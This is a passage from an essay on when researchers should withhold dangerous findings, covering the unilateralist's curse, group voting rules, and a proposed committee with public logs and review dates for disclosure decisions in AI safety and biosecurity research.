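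This is the unilateralist's curse, which arises because one person is enough to release information, as Joliot-Curie showed in 1939 when he refused to join the fission pact. The real risk is lower than calculated when the authors' mistakes are linked. Five colleagues who have read the same papers and trust the same experts may all be right or all be wrong, and if their decisions always matched, the chance of a wrongful publication would stay at 10%.

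The usual remedy is for each author to defer to the group. Authors could take a vote, or each could ask whether most of the others would agree to publish. If the five authors publish only when at least three of them favour it, the chance of a wrongful publication falls from 41% to less than 1%. Authors who can't safely consult each other can still demand stronger evidence than they would if no one else knew. Shevlane and Dafoe's question about what the whole field should do leads to a similar conclusion.

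Deferring to the group does harm when the group is wrong to stay silent. Suppose a warning is badly needed, but each of the five has only a 40% chance of recognising this. If they act independently, there is a 92% chance that at least one of them speaks, but if they need a majority, the chance of a warning falls to 32%. The 40% figure is plausible for a new danger, because people who raise one often meet disbelief, as Szilard and the first people to warn about mirror life did.

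A rule that requires unanimous agreement creates the opposite problem, because any one person can block a warning. If each of five people has a 10% chance of wrongly objecting, a needed warning has a 41% chance of being blocked. PHP's security team had similar trouble agreeing on a repair.

Which rule is better depends partly on which mistake people can correct. An author who stays silent can usually speak later, but can't withdraw an idea that thousands of people have read. This favours deference when the danger is novel and nothing urgent is happening. The case for deference is weaker when the chance to act is passing, for instance because an industry is about to adopt an unsafe design that would be expensive to replace. Deference also doesn't correct a bias that the group shares. Scientists whose grants depend on a line of research may be too ready to publish its results, and a company's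 staff may be too reluctant to embarrass their employer.

### Reviewers who must give reasons

A committee can put deference into practice, but a secret committee may be wrong for years without anyone noticing. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes a procedure meant to prevent this in AI safety research. Researchers would choose between full publication, publication with the dangerous parts removed, restricted disclosure and delayed release, which are similar to the options the American biosecurity board suggested in 2007. Navaie adds rules about who approves the choice and how they must justify it.

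A committee would have to approve each decision to withhold something. It would include the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no connection to the study, and normally an outside expert in the field. They would sign a form stating who might misuse the material and how, how likely and serious the harm would be, whether a milder restriction would be enough, the chosen level of disclosure, and a date or condition for reviewing the decision. Any omission would be a reason to refuse the restriction. For claims that a company or government might use to justify deploying an AI system, Navaie wants a permanent body that keeps minutes.

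A public log would record what kind of material the committee withheld, the date of the next review and the names of the members who signed. Anyone affected could appeal, and at least half the people hearing the appeal would have to be new to the case. The proposal addresses Inglesby's complaint about the horsepox paper, since outsiders could at least see who decided and on what terms. The review date matters as much, because it forces somebody to check whether a secret is still worth keeping. In the botulinum toxin case, such a check might have shown sooner that the danger was smaller than it had looked.

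In biology, the date should only prompt another decision, as in Navaie's version. It should not release the material automatically, as Project Zero's deadline does, because nobody can promise a vaccine in 90 days.

A knowledgeable reader could learn from the public log which team had found something dangerous and roughly what kind of thing it was, much as the missing fission papers had alerted Flyorov. Entries would have to be vague to be safe, which would give outsiders little to appeal against. Unless a secure way to share the material already exists, the committee may also approve a restriction that nobody can carry out, as happened with the H5N1 redaction. Navaie's paper tests only a method for scoring published research, so there is no evidence yet of how well the committee's reviews would work.

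A larger gap in the procedure is that the committee meets only when a researcher wants to withhold something, not when one wants to publish everything. The procedure therefore guards against needless secrecy but does almost nothing about the unilateralist's curse. Esvelt's proposal for confidential review before risky experiments begin would do more to address the curse, because reviewers could object before there was anything to publish. But a funder or an employer would have to make the review compulsory, or the most confident researchers would skip it.

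Journalists, novelists and company executives have no such committee, and probably nobody could force one on them. They could still borrow parts of the idea by choosing advisers with different interests, agreeing beforehand to follow the majority, and writing down their reasons and a date to reconsider. But every adviser is another person who could reveal the secret. If each had a 2% chance of doing so, the chance of a leak would be about 6% with three advisers and about 18% with ten.
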